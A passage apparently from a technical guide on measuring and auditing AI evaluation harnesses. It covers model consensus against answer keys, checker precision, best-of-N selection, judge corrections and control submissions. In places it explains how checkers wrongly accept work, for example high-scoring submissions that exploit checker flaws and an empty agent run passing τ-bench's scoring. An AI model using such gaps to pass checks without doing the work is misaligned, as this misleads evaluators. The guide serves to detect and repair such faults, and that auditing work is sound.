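The idea is that a model that knows the subject can explain why the challenge fails, while one repeating a misconception cannot. Across the first three question sets, 14.0–26.5% of wrong consensuses flipped, compared with 3.3–5.5% of right ones. The documents caused the flips, not the pressure to reconsider. On MedQA, the instruction alone flipped none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents flipped only 1.0% of the wrong ones.

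Most wrong answers survived the challenge, however. When the researchers used the same documents with a neutral instruction on MedQA, 12 of the 100 wrong answers (12.0%) and about 23 of the 646 right ones (3.6%) flipped. A flip therefore raises the chance that the original answer was wrong from 13% to about a third, which is a good reason to ask a clinician. Of the 711 answers that did not flip, 88 (12.4%) were wrong, so an answer that survives the challenge is hardly more trustworthy than before.

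The test is more useful when combined with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another. Wang and colleagues ranked the unanimous MedQA answers by both and kept roughly the top 55%, of which 9.0% were wrong.

### Twelve models against the MMLU key

A December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder seems to point the other way. They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option but the answer key gave a different one. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no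 fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that neither the models nor the key had given.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

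Experts had already found 34 of the 63 errors while re-annotating part of the test for MMLU-Redux (Gema, Leang and colleagues, *Are We Done with MMLU?*). The other 29 were new. The 34 are the strongest part of the evidence because the experts found them without using the twelve models' votes.

The models' votes missed most of the known errors, though. MMLU-Redux had corrected the answer keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those. The other 51 errors (60%) would have gone unnoticed. A single model that matches the wrong key breaks the unanimity.

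If the votes also catch 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux overlooked, then it overlooked roughly 73 in total, and about 44 remain undiscovered beyond the 29 new ones. The true number may well be higher, since errors that experts missed are probably harder for models to catch too.

Other automatic signals have the same weakness. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used patterns in the probabilities that models assign to each option, and found only 22–44% of the nine known flaws in a sample of MMLU questions. With so few flaws, these percentages are very uncertain.

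### Why unanimity did so well on MMLU

Yue and Vance's models were almost never unanimously wrong when the answer key was correct, while Qwen3-8B often was. Much of the difference comes from the strength of the models. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro made 5, 8 and 9 errors on 233 questions. All three could have been wrong together on at most five questions, so at most about 2% of their unanimous answers were wrong. The subject of medicine therefore does not explain Qwen3-8B's high rates.

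Difficulty matters for the same reason. Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA and 79.0% of the time on the harder MedXpertQA. The twelve MMLU models would presumably also agree on wrong answers more often when questions are at the limit of their ability.

The percentages also describe different groups of answers. Wang and colleagues counted errors among all unanimous answers. Yue and Vance looked only at unanimous answers that contradicted the key, where either the models or the key must be wrong. Which of them is usually at fault depends on how often each makes mistakes. Suppose that a test of 1,000 questions has 20 wrong keys, and that two groups of systems both unanimously reject 8 of them:

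| | Strong systems | Weak systems |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys that all systems reject | 8 | 8 |
| Correct keys that all systems reject | 1 | 80 |
| Share of rejected keys that are wrong | 89% | 9% |

The 80 for the weak systems is close to the rate for Qwen3-8B on MedQA, where its answers were unanimous on 59% of questions and wrong on 13.4% of those, or 8% of all questions. A few of those answers may have been right, because Wang and colleagues counted any answer that differed from the key as wrong. When strong systems unanimously reject a key, it is almost always wrong, but when weak systems do, it is right ten times out of eleven, and checking it would waste a reviewer's time.

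Strong models do not always give such a clear result. All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models gave answers that differed from the key on 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. The audit faulted 65 of the 107, some because the question was ambiguous and others because the key was wrong or outdated. Models can therefore agree on an answer that differs from the key without either answer being clearly wrong.

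### Disagreement as a way to find errors

Agreement among submissions doesn't prove an answer correct, but disagreement is an easy way to decide what people should check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that a model verifier had accepted. Claims that a second model judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen ones. The experts found only five errors, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a reviewer with little time should start with the disputed claims. Reviewers still need to check some random claims to estimate how many errors both judges miss.

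Letting the models overrule the key without a person checking is riskier. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a committee of three models had to separate a vision model's real errors from cases where the stored label was wrong. People had checked 100 such cases. The committee missed only 1 of 37 wrong labels, but it also classified 12 of the model's 45 real errors as wrong labels. If a harness corrected its key this way, systems would gain points for mistakes that the committee also makes.

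### Two programs that passed every test

A harness can use disagreement in the same way to check programs that have passed a test suite. It runs two of them on the same new input and compares the outputs, so nobody has to work out the correct output in advance.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a model to search for inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The model reads the problem and both programs, runs them, and writes a small generator for such an input. Its training reward was 1 if the outputs differed, 0 if they matched, and -1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

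One of their examples starts with a row of numbers. A move removes two neighboring numbers and scores the difference between them, after which the row closes up. The task is to find the highest possible total. Two programs had passed every test in the benchmark, but they disagreed on this generated input:

98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96

One returned 159 and the other 167. There can be only one highest total, so at least one program is wrong. The following moves reach 159:

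1. Remove 98 and 77, which scores 21.
2. Remove 86 and 25, which scores 61.
3. Remove 2 and 79, which are now neighbors, and score 77.

This shows that 159 is possible, but ruling out a better sequence of moves that reaches 167 takes a short proof. Three moves remove six numbers and leave one. No move can remove a pair from opposite sides of the number that stays, so the count of numbers on each side of it must be even. Only 98, 2, 25 and 96 meet that condition.

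Each move adds the larger number of a pair and subtracts the smaller. The total is therefore three of the removed numbers minus the other three, which can't exceed the three largest minus the three smallest:

| Number left | Three largest | Three smallest | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 96, 86, 79 | 77, 25, 2 | 157 |
| 2 | 98, 96, 86 | 79, 77, 25 | 99 |
| 25 | 98, 96, 86 | 79, 77, 2 | 122 |
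| 96 | 98, 86, 79 | 77, 25, 2 | 159 |

No sequence can score more than 159, so the program that returned 167 is wrong. Ma and colleagues trace its error to a shortcut that ignores which numbers are neighbors after each move. The other program is right on this input, but it has only passed one more test, and both programs could still share an error on another input.

Ma and colleagues also use generated inputs to choose a program by vote. On each input, the programs that return the most common output each get a vote, and the program with the most votes wins. On OJBench, a set of hard competition problems, a randomly chosen program from a large Qwen model was correct 37.1% of the time. Voting among 64 programs raised this to 44.2% with random inputs and 48.6% with inputs from the trained model. Voting can work well because an output may be any number, so unrelated bugs rarely produce the same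 one. But if most of the programs share a misreading of the problem, a wrong program would still win.

### One right answer or several

When a question has exactly one right answer, disagreement proves that at least one submission is wrong, even if nobody knows the answer. If five programs return 159, 159, 159, 167 and 170, at least two of them are wrong, and all five might be.

The same reasoning puts an upper limit on average accuracy. Suppose two systems give different answers to 30% of the questions. At least one of them is wrong on each of those, so their error rates add up to at least 30% and their average accuracy is at most 85%. Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, since two systems that agree on every question could both score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

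When a task has several right answers, disagreement alone doesn't show that any submission is wrong. If the task is to find two positive whole numbers that add up to 10, "3 and 7" and "4 and 6" are both correct. This can happen even with multiple-choice questions. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an MMLU question in which options C and D name the same logical fallacy. A system that chooses C and one that chooses D are both right, but only one matches the answer key.

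Human disagreement can help identify such questions. Guo examined VQA v2, a set of questions about images in which ten people answered each question. For 34% of the questions that ask for neither a number nor a yes or no, at most four of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions of this kind that every model failed, the share was 79%. When few people and no models give the official answer, the question may be too vague to have a single answer.

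An answer that is marked wrong in many submissions may also be a correct one missing from the key. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on Dutch puzzles that ask for one word to fit three clues. The models produced 18,866 different answers outside the key, too many to check by hand. The researchers reviewed those that occurred at least six times, added the ones that fit all three clues, and rescored every system. This rule favors common answers, so a system that finds an unusual correct word can still lose the point.

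Ma and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they built tests for programs. They ran each new input through several solutions that were supposed to be correct, and discarded the input if too few agreed, because the problem might accept more than one output or one of the solutions might be mislabeled. To keep problems that accept more than one output, a harness needs a checker that tests each output against the specification. In the two-number example, it would check that both are positive whole numbers and add up to 10.

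## How likely an accepted submission is to be correct

Most harnesses use a checker to decide which submissions to accept, rather than comparing submissions with one another. As the median example showed, how likely an accepted submission is to be correct depends on the share of all submissions that are correct as well as on the checker's error rates. With the same checker, 95% of accepted submissions can be correct on an easy task and only 27% on a hard one.

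### From error rates to precision

Let *p* be the share of submissions that are correct, *t* the share of correct submissions that the checker accepts (one minus the false rejection rate), and *f* the false acceptance rate. Suppose a checker with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05 receives 1,000 submissions:

| | Easy task (*p* = 0.5) | Hard task (*p* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions | 500 | 20 |
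| Correct and accepted | 450 | 18 |
| Incorrect submissions | 500 | 980 |
| Incorrect and accepted | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 450/475 ≈ 95% | 18/67 ≈ 27% |

In general, a share *pt* of all submissions are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are incorrect and accepted. Therefore

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The review cost in the section on referees and model judges is one divided by this number.

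An acceptance multiplies the odds that a submission is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 18 for this checker. On the hard task, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 18 to 49, so an accepted submission is still more likely to be wrong than right. Even if the checker accepted every correct submission, precision would rise only from 27% to 29%. Reaching 95% precision would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%, roughly one fiftieth of the current rate.

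Published "false positive rates" can mean either *f* or the share of accepted submissions that are wrong. The two are almost equal on the easy task, at 5% and 5.3%, but on the hard task they are 5% and 73%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for *f* in its formulas and for the share of acceptances that are wrong in its results. Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro appear to use a third denominator, all attempts. It helps to check what the researchers divided by before putting a published rate into the formula.

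### Picking one of many submissions

On a hard task, a user may generate many submissions and use one that the checker accepts. Suppose a harness collects *N* independent submissions to the same task and picks at random among those accepted. Each has a chance *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of being accepted, so the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. Whichever one the harness picks is correct with a probability equal to the precision. The chance of ending up with a correct submission is therefore

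precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to submissions from several systems. For the hard task above, *s* is 0.067:

| Submissions | At least one is correct | At least one is accepted | The one picked is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.9% | 27% |

With 100 submissions, a correct one probably exists, but the harness picks a wrong one almost three-quarters of the time. Going beyond 100 does not make it more likely to pick a correct one, because additional submissions add right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this limit earlier in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, concluding that a weak model cannot match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one, no matter how many attempts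 the weak model gets.

When there is only one submission, a checker can only lower the chance of getting a correct one, because it sometimes rejects correct work and there is no other submission to use instead. In Iyengar's data, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt each. When a model judge also had to approve the patch, the figure fell to 25.1%. The check may still be worthwhile if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

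Because *p* differs between tasks, an analyst should apply the formula to each task and then average the results. For example, across 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

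In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) simulated the ceiling on whole benchmarks. They took stored answers from a small Llama model, added random checker errors, and stopped on each question once the checker accepted an answer. With a perfect checker and an average of at most five attempts per question, the model solved 99.0% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 87.0% of a sample from MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test. With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.25, the share of questions with a truly correct accepted answer leveled off at 90.3% on GSM8K and 63.1% on the MMLU-Pro sample, about 9 and 24 points lower than with the perfect checker.

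### Why answers accepted late are more often wrong

On a single task, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one accepted on the first. Across a set of tasks, the answer accepted on the tenth attempt is less likely to be correct, because the checker usually accepts an answer to an easy task within a few attempts, so most later acceptances are on hard tasks.

Suppose half of the tasks in a set are like the easy task above and half are like the hard one. The harness stops at the first acceptance on each task:

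| First acceptance on attempt | Share from hard tasks | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 14% |
| 5 | 58% | 45% |
| 10 | 96% | 71% |

From the sixth attempt on, more than half of the new acceptances are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the harness should stop after five attempts. This helps explain why Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from wrong answers.

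Rao and colleagues tested the effect on math problems. The model Qwen3-8B generated up to eight answers per problem, and a checker compared each final answer with an answer key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected answer. Three people with PhDs in mathematics then read 100 accepted answers from each group. Each answer had one reader, who didn't know which group it came from. Two model judges each evaluated 1,000 accepted answers per group.

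| Attempts needed | False, by expert reading | False, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False, by Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, chance could easily explain the rise from 28% to 35% but would rarely produce one from 28% to 49%. The groups leave out every problem on which the checker accepted all the answers, so 28% is not a typical error rate for early answers. Many of the false answers probably matched the key despite faulty reasoning, since the model judges were instructed to fail unsupported arguments. Such answers would matter less to someone who needs only the final number than to a developer who trains a model on the accepted solutions, the use that concerned Rao and colleagues.

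*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found that more attempts did not remove such errors. Accuracy was lower under manual checking than under automatic checking for every number of attempts, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks. The precision formula predicts the second result even if the checker's *f* is constant.

### How much a checker improves on the system alone

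Lu and colleagues call the difference between precision and *p* the verifier gain. Resampling can add at most this much. In the first example, the gain is 45 points on the easy task and 25 on the hard one.

The share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for gain. If a system is correct 90% of the time, a checker that accepts everything gives the right verdict 90% of the time, but its gain is zero because the user gets the same mix of answers as without the checker.

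Lu and colleagues tested whether the gain predicts real improvements by running all 144 pairings of 12 open models, with one model solving problems and the other checking. The solver tried up to ten times, and if the checker rejected every attempt, the last one counted. As expected, the measured improvements followed the predicted gains more closely with ten attempts than with three, because the predicted gain is a limit that a harness reaches only after many attempts.

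The full study covered 37 models and nine benchmarks. Gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when it checked solutions from a different model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. In general, checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own.

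Another reason for the small gains from self-checking may be that newer models already check their work as they write, leaving fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

Gains were larger in mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it. All the models had 72 billion parameters or fewer, so the gains may differ in size for today's leading systems.

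### Why the highest score can be a worse choice

Many checkers return a score instead of a plain yes or no, and it seems natural to pick the submission that scores highest. This works only if the very highest scores go to correct submissions. Suppose that 1,000 typical submissions would score as follows, and that the harness accepts anything from 80 up:

| Score | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
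|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| 80–94 | 175 | 25 | 87.5% |
| Below 80 | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |

Of the 220 accepted submissions, 180 are correct, so a random choice among them is correct 82% of the time. If the harness picks the highest score instead, its choice is correct 69% of the time with 10 submissions and only 33% with 100, because a larger group is more likely to include a submission from the top row. With even more submissions, the rate approaches 25%. The 15 incorrect submissions in the top row might exploit a flaw in the checker.

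Iyengar tested Weaver, a method that combines several weak checkers into one score, on answers from a Llama model. On the math benchmark MATH-500, Weaver picked a correct answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On the science test GPQA, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for picking among answers accepted by a single judge call. A trial on tasks with known answers can show which method works better for a particular checker.

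The winning score can also overstate how good the winner is, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably high partly by luck. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, chose the best of eight versions of an airline customer-service agent by its results on one set of tasks. On new tasks, its success rate was 20 points lower. They attribute about 11 of those points to selection, but the confidence interval ran from −8 to 33, and they did not see the drop in a second test on retail tasks.

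### Why a second check adds less than it seems to

If a harness checked each accepted submission again, and the second check made errors independently of the first, the odds that a submission is correct would be multiplied by 18 again. Precision on the hard task would rise from 27% to 87%. If the second check only repeated the first check's verdicts, precision would stay at 27%. Real checkers fall between these two cases, and they share errors for the same reasons that systems give the same wrong answers.

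A majority vote makes each submission more likely to get the verdict that most calls give it. A large vote will almost certainly accept a wrong answer that three quarters of calls accept, and almost certainly reject one that only a quarter accept. Voting therefore lowers precision when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

Iyengar compared one call to a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight models with the majority vote of nine such calls. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Voting raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Average precision per task stayed at about 72%, so the eight extra calls did not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. On GPQA, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers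 by a quarter and increased the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. With 64 submissions per question, using nine calls instead of one raised the chance of picking a correct answer by 4.8 percentage points.

Repeated runs of the same task can also make a checker's measured error rate look more certain than it is. Wang and Qi had a model judge grade 80 runs of the airline agent, four on each of 20 tasks. It wrongly accepted 4 of the 42 failed runs, or about 10%. But all four were runs of the same task, so they amount to one mistake repeated four times. The estimated upper limit on the false acceptance rate is 20% when counting runs, but rises to about 37% when counting tasks. Showing that the rate is no more than 5% would take about 59 different failed tasks with no false acceptances.

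### Correcting a pass rate

The error rates can also be used to estimate how many submissions are truly correct. If *a* is now the reported pass rate, the formula for a system's expected score in the first section becomes *a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. One of their examples is a judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3. If it passes 48% of a system's answers, the corrected estimate is 0.18/0.6, or 30%. This judge's pass rate is higher than the true accuracy of any system that is right less than 75% of the time and lower for any system that is right more often, so weak and strong systems look closer in accuracy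 than they are.

The correction matters most when the observed rate is close to *f*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. It measured *t* at 87.1% and *f* at 3.2%. At those rates, the correction lowers an observed 5% to about 2% but leaves an observed 20% at about 20%.

Dividing by *t* − *f* also magnifies any error in the inputs. Suppose people have labeled 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to measure the judge in the first example. Even if the judge then grades an unlimited number of answers, the estimate of 30% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of that comes from uncertainty about *f*, so labeling more incorrect answers would help more than labeling more correct ones. Lee and colleagues propose labeling a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the remaining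 labels.

The correction is valid only if people's labels are right and the checker accepts correct submissions more often than incorrect ones. If *t* equals *f*, as it did for the median checker, the formula divides by zero. The error rates must also describe the same kind of unit as the pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) used a judge to look for faults in conversations with transaction agents and found that it detected about a fifth of the fault patterns. Because that rate was measured per pattern, it was not suitable for correcting a fault rate per conversational turn. The judge also reported no faults in the main batch, so no correction could estimate the fault rate there.

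The hardest assumption to satisfy is that *t* and *f*, the checker's chances of accepting a correct and an incorrect submission, are the same for the submissions being scored as for the ones people labeled. Different tasks or a different system can easily change these chances. The share of correct submissions does not have to be the same in both groups, as Lee and colleagues show.

### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

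Suppose a checker has a false acceptance rate of 0.02 for two systems but accepts far fewer of system A's correct submissions than of B's:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct (*p*) | 60% | 50% |
| Correct submissions accepted (*t*) | 70% | 95% |
| Reported pass rate | 42.8% | 48.5% |
| Accepted submissions that are correct | 98% | 98% |
| Rejected submissions that are correct | 31% | 5% |

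A is the better system but ranks lower. This could happen if A writes correct but unusual programs and the tests are written around one developer's implementation. Someone has to read the rejected submissions to find the problem, because 98% of the accepted ones are correct for both systems.

Correcting each pass rate with the system's own *t* recovers the true rates of 60% for A and 50% for B. Using the average *t* of 0.825 for both gives 51% for A and 58% for B, which wrongly keeps B ahead and widens its lead from 5.7 points to 7.1.

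The false acceptance rate can also differ between systems. Iyengar compared the original HumanEval tests with a more thorough set and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost in step with accuracy, as Stroebl and colleagues had also found. Stronger models' wrong programs may be closer to correct, so better tests may be needed to expose them. An *f* measured on one model's mistakes can therefore be far too low for a stronger model.

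Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversed ranking in real data. Two judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, and Fiedler measured *t* − *f* separately for each model:

| Subject | Judge | *t* − *f* for Gemma 3 | *t* − *f* for Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
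| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In math, the judges' error rates were fairly similar for the two models, and the corrections worked reasonably well. In biology, Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models with the same error rates produced a confident lead for the less accurate model in at least one comparison. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could also do worse than no correction.

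Fiedler recommends measuring *t* − *f* for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. This requires many of the human labels that using one set of error rates for every system would avoid.

An evaluator who has labels for each system can also use a method that never divides by *t* − *f*. Suppose people find that 58% of a random sample of a system's submissions are correct, while the judge accepts 45% of that sample and 43% of all the submissions. The sample seems slightly better than the rest, so the simplest version of the method lowers the human figure by 2 points, to 56%. A refined version called PPI++ adjusts by less when the judge is unreliable, and it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods can be biased when the labeled sample differs from the submissions being scored, even if the judge's error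 rates are the same for both.

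## Auditing the harness and reporting the results

The calculations in the last section need error rates, which most harness developers don't publish. An audit can estimate them and find faults to repair. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, because a serious fault in the scoring code makes a careful review of its verdicts pointless.

### Control submissions

A control submission is one whose correct verdict the auditor already knows. Each kind detects a different fault:

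| Control | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Accept | A broken environment, a wrong key or a test that no longer runs |
| Different correct solution | Accept | A checker that enforces one format or method |
| Empty submission | Reject | A checker that passes by default or counts an unchanged database as success |
| Deliberately wrong variants | Reject | Requirements that the checker does not test |

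The reference solution is worth submitting even though the task's author presumably ran it once, because tasks can break after release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and found faults in 28. In 12 of these, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had this fault, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. This method catches only changes that affect the reference solution or its tests, so a change that blocks another valid approach can go unnoticed.

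An empty submission can expose a serious scoring fault in a harness, as Chen (2026) found with τ-bench in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. To compute a task's expected result, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database, replays the reference solution and leaves those changes in place. This is harmless in the benchmark's own runner, which doesn't use the database again. Chen's harness, however, scored each conversation separately after it had ended, so it was comparing the reference solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

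When Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 conversations on clean databases, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had been first in a near tie, dropped to third, about 9 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. Scoring the same finished conversation twice would also have revealed the fault, because the two verdicts could differ.

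To find out what such an audit misses, Chen broke the scoring function in 21 ways and ran eight checks on each version in three settings. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the fault measurably changed the function's behavior, and the checks caught 54 of those. All three misses involved the same fault, in which the function hid its own errors. The checks needed submissions that had not done the work to expose a function that ignored the database, and a correct answer with a different spelling to expose one that required exact wording. Chen tested only faults he or she had thought of, so 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown ones.

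Model judges need the same controls. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), an agent benchmark, the judge sometimes gave points to empty outputs. Fixed rules now flag such scores, and a second judge from another model family can reduce them to zero.

### What 60 rejected controls establish

Suppose an auditor submits 60 independent wrong controls and the checker rejects them all. If the false acceptance rate is *f*, this happens with probability

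(1 − *f*)^60.

The probability of seeing no false acceptances in 60 controls is 5% when the false acceptance rate *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, so the 95% upper limit on *f* is about 5%. When there are no false acceptances, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of controls, so an upper limit of 1% requires about 300 controls.

Even 5% is a high limit, because at that rate most of the accepted submissions on the last section's hard task were wrong.

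The calculation also assumes that the controls are independent and resemble the errors that systems make. Sixty programs that all mishandle empty lists test little more than one would. Even a varied set contains only mistakes the auditor could imagine, and an auditor who also wrote the tests may have overlooked the same mistakes in both. Real errors can be much harder to detect than the controls. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of a weak model's wrong programs but 31% of GPT-4o's, so controls modeled on the weak model's mistakes would have greatly underestimated how often the tests accept GPT-4o's.

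Wrong submissions from strong systems make better controls once someone has refuted them. The auditor can collect them from earlier reviews and rerun them whenever the checker changes. Outsiders can also write the controls. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that operate computers, tests its evaluator partly on records that outsiders constructed. Some of the test records are deliberately corrupted and others are valid, and the results include the corrupted records that the evaluator wrongly accepted.

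### Reviewing both accepted and rejected submissions

To measure how often the checker errs on real submissions, the auditor has to review some of them. The auditor draws one random sample from the accepted submissions and another from the rejected ones, mixes them, and removes the verdicts and the systems' names. At least two reviewers then independently judge whether each submission meets the specification, and they may answer "unclear".

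Suppose a harness has accepted 600 of 1,000 submissions, and reviewers examine 100 from each group:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 600 | 400 |
| Reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts found | 5 | 15 |
| Estimated wrong verdicts in the whole group | 30 | 60 |

About 600 − 30 + 60 = 630 submissions are correct, so the score should rise from 60% to 63%. Reviewing only the rejected submissions would add the 60 without subtracting the 30. The score would then be 66%, which is as far above 63% as the original score was below it.

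The same numbers give a false acceptance rate of 30/370, or 8%, and a false rejection rate of 60/630, or 10%. Both rates are rough, because when five of 100 accepted submissions have wrong verdicts, the true share of wrong acceptances could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

Audits often examine only failures, partly because developers have a reason to dispute a lost point but not an undeserved pass. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks, for example, relied heavily on failed attempts. A review that examines only suspicious passes, like the one in *OmniStepBench*, has the opposite bias because it can only lower scores.

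*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 150 recorded failures. Two AI models from different companies labeled all the failures separately. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 cases on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed, without seeing the models' labels or each other's.

The review found 16 failures in which the agent had done the task and seven in which the task was broken, so 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. Five more cases were unclear. The 15.3% is a share of rejections, not a false rejection rate, and Dong and colleagues note that false acceptances cannot be detected from their sample. The review therefore justifies repairing particular tasks, but it cannot show whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

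Reviewing both accepted and rejected results is feasible. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 tasks from four benchmarks of agents that use software tools. They disagreed with 92 of the verdicts (18.5%). The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. On 112 tasks from τ²-Bench Retail, they found eight wrong rejections and three wrong acceptances. Correcting all 11 would raise the score by 4.5 points, while correcting only the rejections would raise it by 7.1.

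In one of the wrong acceptances, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent passed the customer to a human without making the return. The database was unchanged and no rule required the return, so the harness recorded a success, which a review of failures would have missed.

### Looking for mismatches within a task

Some faults are visible before any system attempts the task, because two parts of the task contradict each other. *AgentSuite* (Suh et al., ICML 2026) introduces COBA, an automated auditor that looks for such contradictions. It compares four parts of each task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. Fixed rules catch some mismatches, and a language model helps review the rest. On widely used agent benchmarks, COBA's findings closely matched those of expert reviewers, and the flawed tasks could change how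 models scored.

Vaghasiya and colleagues describe a task with this kind of mismatch. A user wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of the two remaining reservations ($402 and $306). It also made every expected change to the database, but it failed the task because the scoring rule required the text "1628", a total that included the reservations the user was canceling. An auditor could find this error just by comparing the request with the expected answer.

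*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) takes a similar approach, looking for inconsistencies among instructions, reference solutions, evaluators and environments, and proposing repairs for experts to consider. Experts still have to decide because automated reviewers raise many false alarms. On Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues' AI workflow flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that needed repair, along with 15 that did not. These figures may overstate its accuracy, since the workflow had helped choose the repairs. Such a workflow can narrow down what people need to read, but tasks it does not flag may still be faulty.

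### Reviewing the logs

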